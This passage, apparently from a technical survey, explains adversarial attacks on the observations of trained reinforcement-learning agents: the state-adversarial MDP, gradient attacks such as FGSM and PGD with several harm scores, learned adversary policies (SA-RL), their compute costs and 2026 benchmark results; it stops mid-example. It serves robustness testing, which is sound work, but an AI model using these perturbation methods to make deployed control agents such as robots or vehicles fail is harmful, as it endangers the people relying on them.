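# Learning-based and optimisation-based adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning: training cost and tractability in high dimensions

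## How a trained agent's observations are attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act in an environment. An adversarial attack on observations makes a series of small changes to a trained agent's input to make it act badly. The attacker changes only the numbers the agent receives from the environment, not the environment itself or the agent's parameters. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) note at the start of *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that such changes are enough to make agents fail.

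The Atari game Pong serves as a running example. The agent and the game's built-in player each move a paddle to hit a ball back and forth. The state is everything that affects what can happen next, such as the positions of the paddles and ball and the ball's velocity. The observation is what the agent receives of the state, which in Pong is the picture on the screen. At each step the agent picks an action, such as moving its paddle up, and receives a reward: 1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 otherwise. A match, or episode, ends when either side has 21 points, so the return, which is the total reward of an episode, ranges from −21 to 21. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the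 return with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ to the power t, so later rewards count for less. Theory mostly uses this discounted sum, while published game scores are plain totals.

In deep reinforcement learning the policy comes from a neural network, and three training algorithms recur in attack experiments:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate each action's Q-value, the return to expect after taking it, and picks the action with the highest estimate.
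- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an actor, which gives action probabilities, together with a critic, which estimates how good the current state is.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) also adjusts the action probabilities directly, but clips each update so that the policy cannot move far at once.

Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that imperceptible noise can fool trained agents, as it can image classifiers. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces how attacks developed from there, first to ones that use the critic's gradients and then to adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel of the Pong screen by at most one brightness level out of 255, and a DQN agent's average return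 fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible score. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) found that an A2C agent still scored 21 at Pong when they added random noise to its input, but scored −21 with gradient-based noise at the same limit.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, and probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Zhang and colleagues (2020) add an adversary ν and, for every state s, a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may put in place of s. They call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP.

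1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a perturbed observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The victim, which is the trained agent under test, receives ŝ and draws its action a from π(a | ŝ).
4. The environment works out the reward and the next state from a and the true s.

The last step sets this problem apart from its neighbours. Altering the pixels of an Atari screen does not move any object in the game, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out, and a wrong GPS reading does not move the car. Work on changed masses or friction, on hostile opponents inside the game, or on tampering with training data studies other threats and needs other models. (The formalism also treats the victim's clean input as the state itself. For Pong this is a simplification, since a single screen does not show which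 way the ball is going.)

In most experiments B(s) is a small box around s:

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an attack may change every pixel at once, each by up to ε. The perturbation limit ε is also called the "budget" or "attack radius". *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) still uses exactly this set of allowed perturbations, and *WMAttack* (2026), which is about testing agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, refers to the same framework.

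The adversary's goal is to minimise the victim's expected return while π stays fixed. Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from s onwards under the best possible adversary. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

For each candidate ŝ, the right-hand side adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the victim might take and the states that might follow. The adversary picks the candidate with the lowest total. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this rule repeatedly converges to V, so the worst case can be computed directly for a small problem with known dynamics. This is harder for a video game because the attacker seldom knows the probabilities p and must also account for future harm through V(s′).

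A three-state example from the same paper shows how far such an attack can lower a policy's value. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and has a value of 100. An adversary that can show the victim any state in place of any other can make it choose wrongly every time, which reduces the value to 0. A policy that tosses a coin is worth 50 with or without the adversary, because its choice does not depend on its input. The example involves no neural network, and in their 2021 paper Zhang and colleagues accordingly separate two weaknesses: a network may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input, and a policy may be fragile even when its features are perfect.

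### How large the observations and actions are

The cost of an attack depends heavily on how many numbers an observation contains. The standard preparation for Atari shrinks each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 7,056 numbers. Since one image does not show motion, most agents receive the last four together, or 28,224 numbers. The action, by contrast, is one choice out of at most 18. The other common test bed is MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent drives the joints of a simulated robot. Its observations are short lists of positions and velocities, and its actions are continuous forces. The limits in the table below are those of Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper for single Atari frames and, for the rest, of Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*

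| Environment | Numbers in one observation | Action | ε in the ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, single frame | 7,056 | one of at most 18 | 1/255 (about 0.004) |
| Atari, four frames | 28,224 | one of at most 18 | 0.0002 to 0.005 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 3 joint forces | 0.075 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | 6 joint forces | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 joint forces | 0.15 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 8 joint forces | 0.15 |

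The Atari limits apply to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, while the MuJoCo limits apply to normalised measurements, so a MuJoCo limit of 0.05 is roughly a twentieth of a measurement's usual spread. The meaning of ε also depends on the norm. Qiaoben and colleagues measure their Atari perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line length. Changing each of 28,224 numbers by ε produces an ℓ2 length of 168ε. A reader comparing limits across papers therefore has to check the norm, and any scaling by the number of pixels, before concluding that one attack made smaller changes than another.

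### Why developers attack their own agents

No disturbance within the limit, whether from a faulty sensor or an intruder, can push the victim's expected return below its expected return under the best adversary. Sun and colleagues frame testing as finding a given agent's worst-case performance at a given ε. Developers also use attacks during training to make the agent more robust, which likewise works only as well as the attack does.

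Practical attacks are not guaranteed to find the agent's minimum return. Apart from sampling error, a return measured under attack is therefore at or above the true worst case, and a weak attack makes the agent look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 results for one PPO agent on Hopper, all at ε = 0.075, show how much the measured return can depend on the attack. The agent's average return was 3,168 without an attack and 2,915 under random noise. An attack that used the agent's own critic reduced it to 1,799, still more than half the unattacked return, but the strongest of the five attacks they tried reduced it to 734.

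A proof would be safer than an attack, and a tester can sometimes prove that no allowed perturbation changes a single action by bounding the network's outputs over all of B(s). For DQN agents trained for robustness, Zhang and colleagues certified every action this way on Pong, but only 47.5% of actions on RoadRunner. Each uncertified step leaves several actions possible, and each action leads to a different future. With m possible actions at each of n such steps, the tester would have to run m to the power n trajectories to find the worst return. This is infeasible for most tasks, so testers have to use attacks instead.

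### Two families of attack and the access they need

Qiaoben and colleagues divide attacks on observations into two families. An optimisation-based attack solves a separate small problem for each observation: it searches B(s) for the point that does the most harm as measured by a proxy, such as the probability of the victim's preferred action. It usually follows the gradient of the victim's network with respect to the input, in one step (FGSM, the fast gradient sign method) or several (PGD, projected gradient descent). A learning-based attack trains an adversary policy over many episodes, using the negative of the victim's reward as the adversary's reward. In SA-RL, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trained network outputs the whole perturbation.

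Optimisation-based attacks ignore the future term in the equation for V(s) or replace it with something easier to compute. Learning-based attacks estimate the term from experience, which they gather by running episodes.

An attacker with white-box access has the victim's parameters and can compute gradients through its network. An attacker with black-box access can only run the victim and record what it does. The usual gradient methods need white-box access. SA-RL does not, because it treats the victim as part of the environment, but it needs many episodes with that victim and a record of the rewards. White-box access to the victim does not imply knowledge of the environment. Sun and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows the victim's policy in full but can only observe how the game responds. Developers who test their own agents normally have white-box access, so their choice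 between learning-based and optimisation-based attacks depends on the resources each needs and how strong it is.

Robust Sarsa (RS) combines learning with optimisation. It first trains a network to estimate the victim's Q-values, then uses the network's gradients to compute a perturbation at every step. Andam and colleagues class it as a learned adversary, while Qiaoben and colleagues class it as an optimisation-based attack. RS trains a value estimate rather than an attacking policy, which supports the second classification, but the computation it requires still includes that training.

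### Four kinds of cost

An attack requires environment steps, gradient passes, running time and training runs, and a method that needs little of one can need a lot of another.

Learning-based attacks use millions of environment steps, which are interactions with the simulator. Atari papers sometimes count frames instead, and don't always keep the two units separate. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe the same DQN training as both 6 million frames and 6 million steps. These counts differ by a factor of four when each action lasts for four frames, as is common.

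The main computation in an optimisation-based attack is the gradient pass, which is one run forwards and backwards through the victim's network. Ten-step PGD takes 10,000 passes to attack every step of a 1,000-step episode, and a test over 50 such episodes takes 500,000.

Running time depends on the hardware and on whether the simulator or the network is slower. Zhang and colleagues report that training an ordinary DQN agent on Atari takes about 15 hours on one graphics card. For their MuJoCo agents, which use PPO or DDPG (an algorithm for continuous actions), adding a ten-step inner optimisation did not make training take ten times as long, because the simulator took up most of the time in many environments.

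The compute needed for repeated training runs is easy to overlook. A learning-based attack has settings, such as learning rates, and a poor choice yields a harmless adversary. Sun and colleagues trained 50 adversaries with their method for their MuJoCo tests and reported the strongest. Andam and colleagues found that the settings that work best against one agent often fail against another. They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier work. Testing agents from six training methods took them about 8,292 processor-hours per environment.

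### One attack under several names

The same attack often appears under different names, and a reader comparing results can easily take one method for two.

| What the attack does | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Sun and colleagues | Qiaoben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the preferred action less likely | untargeted PGD | MinBest | Deterministic MAD |
| Changes the action distribution most | MAD | MaxDiff | Stochastic MAD |
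| Steers towards the action with the lowest estimated value | Critic | MinQ | Critic |
| Does the same with a separately trained value network | RS | RS | RS |
| Trains a network to output the perturbation | "Optimal" attack, in the 2021 paper | SA-RL | "Optimal" attack |

MAD stands for maximal action difference. Sun and colleagues also describe a variant, MaxWorst, which makes the lowest-valued action as likely as possible. If the victim always takes its top-ranked action and both attacks use the victim's own Q-values, MaxWorst is equivalent to MinQ. Zhang and colleagues themselves put "Optimal" in quotation marks. Their theory guarantees that an optimal adversary exists, but a neural network trained for a limited time only approximates it. SA-DQN and SA-PPO are victims, not attacks; Zhang and colleagues trained them to resist perturbations.

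## Computing a perturbation at every step

A tester who has the victim's parameters can run an optimisation-based attack straight away, since most such attacks need no training. After fixing ε and its norm, the tester does three things at every step of an episode:

1. Define a score L that estimates how harmful the victim's response to a given input would be.
2. Use the gradient of L with respect to the input to find a point ŝ in B(s) with a high score.
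3. Clip ŝ to the valid range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels, and pass it to the victim.

The result is the average return over many episodes. The tester also needs the return without an attack and under random noise of the same size. Comparing the attack with the noise shows how much of the damage comes from choosing the perturbation's direction rather than from its size.

### From a gradient to a perturbation

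Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took FGSM from image classification and applied it to trained agents. Its derivation starts with a linear score, L(s) = w·s, which has one weight for each of the d numbers in the observation. Adding a perturbation η changes L by the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. If no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every number moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

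η = ε sign(w)

L then rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). A neural network is not linear, but inside a small box its gradient gives a usable linear approximation. FGSM therefore puts the gradient in place of w:

ŝ = s + ε sign(∇L(s))

Other norms give different perturbations. For an ℓ2 limit of ε√d, the perturbation that most increases the linearised loss is η = ε√d ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂. For an ℓ1 limit of εd, the attack uses its whole budget on the inputs with the largest gradients, pushing each to its maximum or minimum. With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 inputs, the budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 inputs from black to white. In one Pong example from Huang and colleagues, an ℓ1 attack added a fake ball below the real one.

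PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

ŝₖ₊₁ = Π( ŝₖ + α sign(∇L(ŝₖ)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any number outside the box back to the nearest edge. PGD can follow a curved score, whereas FGSM extrapolates along a single straight line. However, each extra PGD step requires another gradient pass.

### Four ways to score harm

MinBest makes the victim's preferred action less likely. If a⁺ is that action at the true observation s, the score is

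L(ŝ) = −log π(a⁺ | ŝ)

This assumes that a well-trained victim's preferred action is right, and it does not identify the worst alternative. DQN needs an adjustment because it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the input almost never alters that choice, so the gradient of the choice with respect to the input is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore use a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities, each proportional to exp(Q). They use these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

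MAD moves the whole action distribution as far as possible from the original. Its usual score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

L(ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / π(a | ŝ) ]

The attack also works for continuous actions. When the victim draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ and fixed covariance Σ, the score becomes ½(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)), so the attack pushes the mean action away from its original value, μ(s).

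The theory behind MAD is a bound that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020. The most that an optimal adversary can take from the victim's value is C times the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), where that distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and

C = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] max |R|

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, C is 19,802. The value can fall by at most 200, from 100 to −100, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 1%. The bound also only caps the loss, so a large change in the action distribution may still cause a small loss.

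In MAD, the divergence is at its minimum of zero when ŝ = s, and its gradient is therefore also zero. An implementation that starts exactly at s gets no gradient except rounding error, so the tester has to start from a small random displacement.

MinQ uses an estimate Q of how much return each action leads to, and minimises

Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a)

The policy sees the false observation ŝ, but Q takes the true state s, because that is the state the action affects. An attacker can use a DQN victim's own Q, but not an A2C victim's critic, which rates states rather than actions. Zhang and colleagues found that even when the critic learned during training does rate actions, it is often a poor guide to choosing perturbations.

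Robust Sarsa replaces that critic. It lets the fixed victim play, records what happens, and trains a new network so that

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward and a′ is the action the victim takes next. It also discourages the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, which gives the attack a steadier gradient.

The outcome can depend heavily on how well that network turns out. Sun and colleagues trained 30 such networks per victim and reported the strongest attack, which left a PPO agent on Hopper with a return of 794. Qiaoben and colleagues attacked a Hopper agent of similar strength, also released by Zhang's group, at almost the same limit (0.07 instead of 0.075) and reported a return of 2,808, compared with 3,290 without an attack. Tuning is the most likely reason for most of the difference between the two attacks. A tester who ran only the weaker one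 would have concluded that the agent was nearly unharmed.

### One attacked Pong frame

Suppose a DQN victim playing Pong is about to move its paddle to meet the ball. The tester attacks with FGSM and MinBest at ε = 0.001.

A forward pass turns the 28,224 input numbers into one Q-value per action, and the softmax and logarithm convert the Q-values into the score. A backward pass then gives the derivative of the score with respect to all 28,224 inputs at once. The tester adds 0.001 to each input with a positive derivative and subtracts 0.001 from each with a negative one. When the victim runs a forward pass on the altered picture, a different action has the highest Q-value. In the frame that Huang and colleagues show, the victim misses the ball and loses the point.

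An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why such a small change is enough. Say the best action leads the runner-up by 0.3, and the derivative of that lead has magnitude 0.02 for every input. FGSM shrinks the lead by 0.001 × 0.02 × 28,224, or about 0.56, which reverses the order. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the lead by only 0.001 × 0.02 × √28,224, or about 0.003. The advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so a large image helps an attacker who has gradients. A larger image also doesn't lengthen the search, because one backward pass covers every pixel.

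Saving the image in an ordinary file removes a perturbation of 0.001, as Huang and colleagues note, because the change is less than half a brightness level and is lost in rounding to whole levels. The attack therefore works only on the numbers that enter the network after preprocessing. A tester worried about tampered screens or cameras should round ŝ to whole levels before giving it to the victim, and needs an ε of at least 1/255.

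The table counts network passes, including the one the victim needs to act. MAD needs one more forward pass per step to obtain the original distribution.

| | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step | Total for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 50,000 |
| FGSM | 2 | 1 | 150,000 |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 10 | 1,050,000 |

### What these attacks did to undefended agents

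Huang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with DQN and two methods that adjust action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. They attacked up to three of the best agents for each combination of game and training method, and averaged the return over ten episodes. In many cases FGSM at ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable. At equal ε, the ℓ1 version reduced the return most, but it is easier to see because it changes a few pixels by a lot.

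Four years later Qiaoben and colleagues compared three scores on undefended DQN agents, each with FGSM and with ten-step PGD. The nominal ℓ2 limits on the perturbation were 0.007 for Qbert, 0.004 for Pong, 0.012 for SpaceInvaders and 0.014 for BeamRider. The results are average returns over five episodes.

| Attack | Qbert | Pong | SpaceInvaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,402 | 20.5 | 509 | 2,252 |
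| Random noise | 7,380 | 19.9 | 217 | 976 |
| MinQ, FGSM | 192.5 | −19.0 | 101 | 134 |
| MinQ, PGD | 157.5 | −19.7 | 96 | 150 |
| MinBest, FGSM | 275 | −20.6 | 80 | 189 |
| MinBest, PGD | 210 | −21.0 | 172 | 211 |
| MAD, FGSM | 246 | −18.3 | 111 | 451 |
| MAD, PGD | 237.5 | −20.9 | 190 | 526 |

On Qbert, noise reduced the return by about a fifth and ten-step MinQ reduced it by 98%. On SpaceInvaders and BeamRider, the limits were so loose that noise alone removed more than half of the return. The ranking of the attacks is less certain than the overall effect because five episodes is a small sample. For example, MinBest's result of 210 on Qbert has a standard deviation of 206.

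Ten-step PGD did not reliably reduce the return more than one-step FGSM. Across the three scores and four games, PGD gave the lower average return in 7 of 12 comparisons on the DQN agents, but in only 2 of 12 on the A2C agents. On Qbert, the A2C agents' return under PGD was more than twice their return under FGSM with every score. An optimiser that does better on the score at each step can therefore still leave the agent with a higher return.

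Sun and colleagues averaged over 1,000 episodes and used much smaller limits, so their comparison is more precise. In their tests, adding momentum and ten iterations to MinBest lowered the return in 12 of 13 combinations of game and agent and left it unchanged in the other. No score was best everywhere:

- On Pong at ε = 0.0002, MinBest reduced a DQN agent from 21 to −10, while MinQ left it at 14 and MAD at 15.
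- On RoadRunner, where the unattacked agent scored 46,278, MinQ left 5,765, MinBest 17,012 and MAD 36,074.
- On Seaquest with an A2C agent, MAD left 46 and MinBest 356.

A tester should therefore run the attack with every score that the victim allows and keep the lowest return. Repeating the attack that gives it on fresh episodes provides a fairer estimate, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low. These results are for agents that were not trained to resist attacks, and agents trained to withstand perturbations lose much less return under the same methods.

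### The lack of planning

All these attacks maximise a score for the current step, but the action that does the most harm now can prevent much greater harm later. A game with two decisions shows this. In state 1, the victim's choice leads to state 2, while the other action ends the game with a reward of 1. In state 2, the victim's choice gives a reward of 2, while the other action gives −10. Without an attack, the victim receives 2. Suppose ε is large enough to flip its action in either state.

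MinBest and MAD both flip the action in state 1, which ends the game with a return of 1. An attacker who flips the action only in state 2 brings the return down to −10. Solving the equation for V(s) in the previous section backwards gives this result. State 2 is worth min(2, −10) = −10 under the best adversary, so state 1 is worth min(1, −10) = −10.

MinQ also fails, although a Q-value is meant to account for future rewards. In state 1 the victim's Q-values are 2 for going on and 1 for stopping, so MinQ steers it towards stopping. The 2 is correct only if nobody attacks in state 2. Qiaoben and colleagues call this the pessimistic assumption, because it means expecting the victim to do about as well under attack as without it. Robust Sarsa has the same flaw, because its network also estimates the victim's return without later attacks.

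Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for victims that choose at random and attacks that can shift the probabilities only a little. With the rewards above, suppose the victim never takes the low-reward action in state 2 unless attacked, and an attack can raise that action's probability to p. State 2 is then worth 2 − 12p, which is below 1 when p exceeds 1/12. In that case the best adversary makes the move to state 2 more likely, whereas MinBest makes it less likely. They prove that for some environments and victims, no solution of MinBest is an optimal adversary. For MAD and MinQ they prove the weaker result that the solutions can include adversaries that are not optimal.

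An optimal attacker has to choose both when to attack and which wrong action to cause. Qiaoben and colleagues illustrate this with two grid worlds. In the first, the victim's best route and the attacker's preferred route pass through the same cell in the same direction, so an attack that disturbs the victim at every step pushes it off the attacker's route and cannot be optimal. In the second, the attacker may skip steps, but its method only drives the victim away from the move it prefers, without controlling which move replaces it, and neither move leads to the worst cell.

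These proofs show that a gap can exist but don't establish its size in a typical task. On Pong at a limit of 0.004, ten-step MinBest already reached the minimum return of −21, so planning could not have lowered it further. The gap should matter more where serious harm requires several coordinated mistakes, as when an attacker steers a robot towards a ledge it would normally avoid. Closing the gap requires information about how the environment responds, which Qiaoben and colleagues' two-stage attack gets by training a policy to seek the lowest return.

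### Current practice

Per-step attacks were still the standard test in 2026. Three comparisons published that year cover very different agents, and none includes a trained adversary policy.

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a software library with FGSM, ten-step PGD and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential inputs at each iteration. They tested it on LunarLander, a landing task with 8 numbers per observation, and on Highway, a driving task with 25. They ran 115,200 episodes to test 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. They plot the return against ε from 0 to 0.05 and divide the area under the curve by the area for the unattacked agent, so a score of 1 means no loss of return. The table gives the results without any defence. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a training algorithm for continuous actions.

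| Victim | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

FGSM did more damage than PGD to the LunarLander DQN agent, which may be partly due to PGD's step size, set by default in the library to α = ε/10. Starting from s, PGD moves a number in s to the edge of the box only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps, whereas FGSM moves every number there in one step. A larger step size or several random starts would make the comparison fairer.

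The values above 1 for PPO on LunarLander do not indicate robustness, because that agent had learned the task badly and, as Mohan and colleagues suggest, small disturbances sometimes helped it. They describe the Highway agents as largely robust to attack, but the Highway PPO agent's score also stayed at 1.000 under every defence, including ones that cut the SAC agent's score by more than two thirds. An agent that hardly uses its observations would produce the same figures. The result also does not show how the agents would perform against an adversary that plans.

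Some defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious inputs lowered the DQN agent's score to about −2. Averaging the last few observations did help, raising the LunarLander SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752.

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) study teams of agents that must keep a safety cost low while earning reward. The attacker alters what some of the agents observe and tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward, so that the attack goes unnoticed. They compare their own attack, MinMax, with random noise, MAD, and two attacks guided by a critic, Max-Cost and Max-Reward. MinMax uses a critic to pick harmful actions for the compromised agents, assuming that their teammates will try to compensate, and then computes perturbations that bring about those actions.

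MAD did poorly because a large change of action is not necessarily dangerous. In a simulated hand controlled by six agents, three of them compromised, noise and MAD both left the safety cost of one team at 0. Max-Cost raised it to 18.6, and the version of MinMax that follows the cost critic raised it to 21.4, with the reward slightly above normal. The advantage was less clear against another team, where random noise produced a cost of 128.8, MAD 97.6 and MinMax 129.8, although noise also reduced the reward.

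Zhu and colleagues also found that a larger ε did not always raise the cost, and that their attack was strongest at an ε of around 0.06 when two or three agents were compromised. A larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one, so the true worst case cannot become milder as ε grows. If the measured cost falls as ε grows, the attack is missing stronger perturbations that are available. One likely cause is that the critics estimate the future of a team that is not under attack, a flaw that MinQ shares.

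The critic-based attacks were also slow. With two compromised agents, Max-Cost and Max-Reward took about 0.4 seconds per attacked step and MinMax about 0.6. At 0.4 seconds, an episode of 1,000 steps takes nearly seven minutes.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on agents with world models. Such an agent compresses each image into an internal state, carries a memory from step to step, and learns to predict how the state will change. The benchmark covers four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated control tasks, and combines FGSM and ten-step PGD with five scores. Policy divergence is the same as MAD. Policy entropy makes the victim's choice of action more random, and value suppression searches for an image to which the critic assigns a very low value. The other two scores disturb the internal state or make it differ from the agent's own prediction.

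Value suppression was the strongest in 32 of the 80 agent-task pairs, policy entropy in 28 and policy divergence in 12. The two scores aimed at the world model were strongest in 4 pairs each. These counts exaggerate the differences. For the most robust agent, the average normalised return on the DeepMind Control Suite tasks, which were half of the total, was 0.350 under value suppression and 0.351 under policy divergence. Value suppression lowers the critic's rating of the false image, whereas MinQ uses the estimated value of an action in the true state. A very low rating under value suppression therefore need not mean that the victim is about to do something harmful.

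In the same study, two defences that clean up the image, JPEG compression and median filtering, recovered part of the lost return when the attacker ignored them, but much less when the attacker also computed gradients through them. The attacks in RoAd-RL take their gradients from the policy alone, so its more favourable results for defences may be too optimistic.

The harm also depended on when and how often the attack was applied. On four of the tasks, value suppression at every frame reduced the same agent's normalised return to 0.442. Attacking only the first half of the episode reduced it to 0.678, and attacking only the second half reduced it to 0.737. Attacking every second frame also reduced it to 0.678, but attacking every fourth frame reduced it only to 0.890. The authors think early attacks did more harm because the agent's memory carries a false belief forward after the images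 are clean again. But an agent without memory could show the same pattern, because a robot that falls early loses more of the episode than one that falls late.

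## Training an adversary policy

Per-step attacks cannot plan because they do not estimate what later attacks will achieve. SA-RL learns this estimate by trial and error, using the same algorithms that train ordinary agents. The attacker takes the place of the agent, and the victim becomes part of the environment.

### The training loop

The tester freezes the victim's parameters and creates a second neural network, the adversary. In their 2021 MuJoCo tests, Zhang and colleagues gave it the same size as the victim's network, two hidden layers of 64 units. Each step of training then runs as follows:

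1. The adversary receives the true observation s and draws a perturbation Δ from a distribution ν(Δ | s). Δ has one number for each number in s.
2. The attack code adds Δ to s and moves the sum to the nearest point of B(s), which gives ŝ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each number to within ε of its true value.
3. The victim receives ŝ and acts.
4. The simulator returns a reward r and the next true state s′.
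5. The code stores s, Δ, −r and s′ as one step of the adversary's experience.

After each batch of steps, PPO or another standard algorithm updates the adversary's network to increase the adversary's return.

On Hopper, the observation has 11 numbers, so the adversary outputs 11. If one reading is 0.40 and the adversary outputs a change of 0.12, the limit reduces the change to 0.075 and the altered reading is 0.475. The victim turns the 11 altered readings into three joint forces. If the resulting movement earns the victim a reward of 3, the adversary receives −3. An episode ends when the robot falls, so the adversary can also reduce its total penalty by making the robot fall early.

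### The adversary's decision process

The method rests on a lemma that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020. For a fixed victim, the best adversary is the optimal policy of a new, ordinary Markov decision process. This process has the same states as the original, but its actions are also states: choosing the action â means showing the victim â in place of s. The probability of moving from s to s′ is

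p̂(s′ | s, â) = Σₐ π(a | â) p(s′ | s, a)

The adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's expected reward for that move:

R̂(s, â, s′) = − Σₐ π(a | â) p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) / p̂(s′ | s, â)

The fraction averages the victim's reward over its possible actions, weighting each action by how likely it was to have led to s′. If â lies outside B(s), the adversary receives a penalty C, which must outweigh anything it could gain by breaking the limit. With γ = 0.99 and victim rewards between 0 and 1, an adversary that respects the limit loses at most 100 in total, so any C below −100 is enough. SA-RL does not need the penalty because clipping keeps every perturbation inside B(s).

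The proof shows that, for any adversary that stays within the limit, the adversary's value in the new process is the negative of the victim's value under attack, so maximising the adversary's value minimises the victim's. Standard theory then guarantees that some optimal adversary is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

The lemma assumes that the victim is fixed and that its action depends only on the current observation. Because π appears in the formula for p̂, an adversary trained against one victim has no guarantee against another. A victim with memory violates the second assumption. When Zhang and colleagues tested victims that used an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, they gave the adversary an LSTM too.

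In 2026, Andam and colleagues still describe the learned adversary as having an action space equal to the state space. The size of the adversary's output therefore depends on how many numbers the victim observes, even when the victim has few actions.

### Planning without the victim's gradients

PPO trains a critic alongside the adversary, and the critic's estimates account for the adversary's later attacks. As the adversary approaches the optimum, an accurate critic's estimate approaches −V(s), the future term that per-step attacks leave out.

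The two-decision game from the previous section shows the difference. Leaving the victim alone gives the adversary −2, flipping the action in state 1 gives −1, and flipping it only in state 2 gives 10. Once the adversary has flipped the action in state 2 a few times, its critic assigns that state a high value, and the updates then favour perturbations that leave the victim's action in state 1 unchanged. But the adversary has to discover the flip in state 2 by chance, and if its random perturbations almost never cause it, the adversary may learn a policy that earns only −1.

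The update needs no derivative of the victim. In its simplest form, a policy-gradient method changes the adversary's parameters φ in the direction

average of A · ∇ log ν(Δ | s)

where the gradient is with respect to φ and A measures how much better the outcome was than the critic expected. Perturbations that worked better than expected become more likely. The victim affects A through the rewards, but the only network the formula differentiates is the adversary's own. That is why SA-RL works with black-box access.

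Sun and colleagues call an attack's formulation optimal if every solution to its objective is an optimal adversary. SA-RL meets this definition, but training may not find such a solution.

The tester can also replace −r with another measure of harm. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study agents that must keep a safety cost below a threshold. They prove that optimal deterministic adversaries also exist for maximising the victim's cost and for maximising its reward. Maximising the reward is harmful when the victim is already the best policy that obeys the threshold, because any policy with a higher return must break it. Liu and colleagues compute their attacks from critics' gradients, but a tester could train an adversary for the same goals by changing only the reward in step 5 of the loop.

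### A gridworld with no neural network

Zhang and colleagues built a gridworld in 2021 that, like the three-state example from 2020, shows a weakness that does not come from a neural network. The grid contains a target and several traps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, which ends the game, and a reward of −1 for entering a trap, after which the game continues. The agent has an exact table of the best action in each cell, and without an attack it goes straight to the target.

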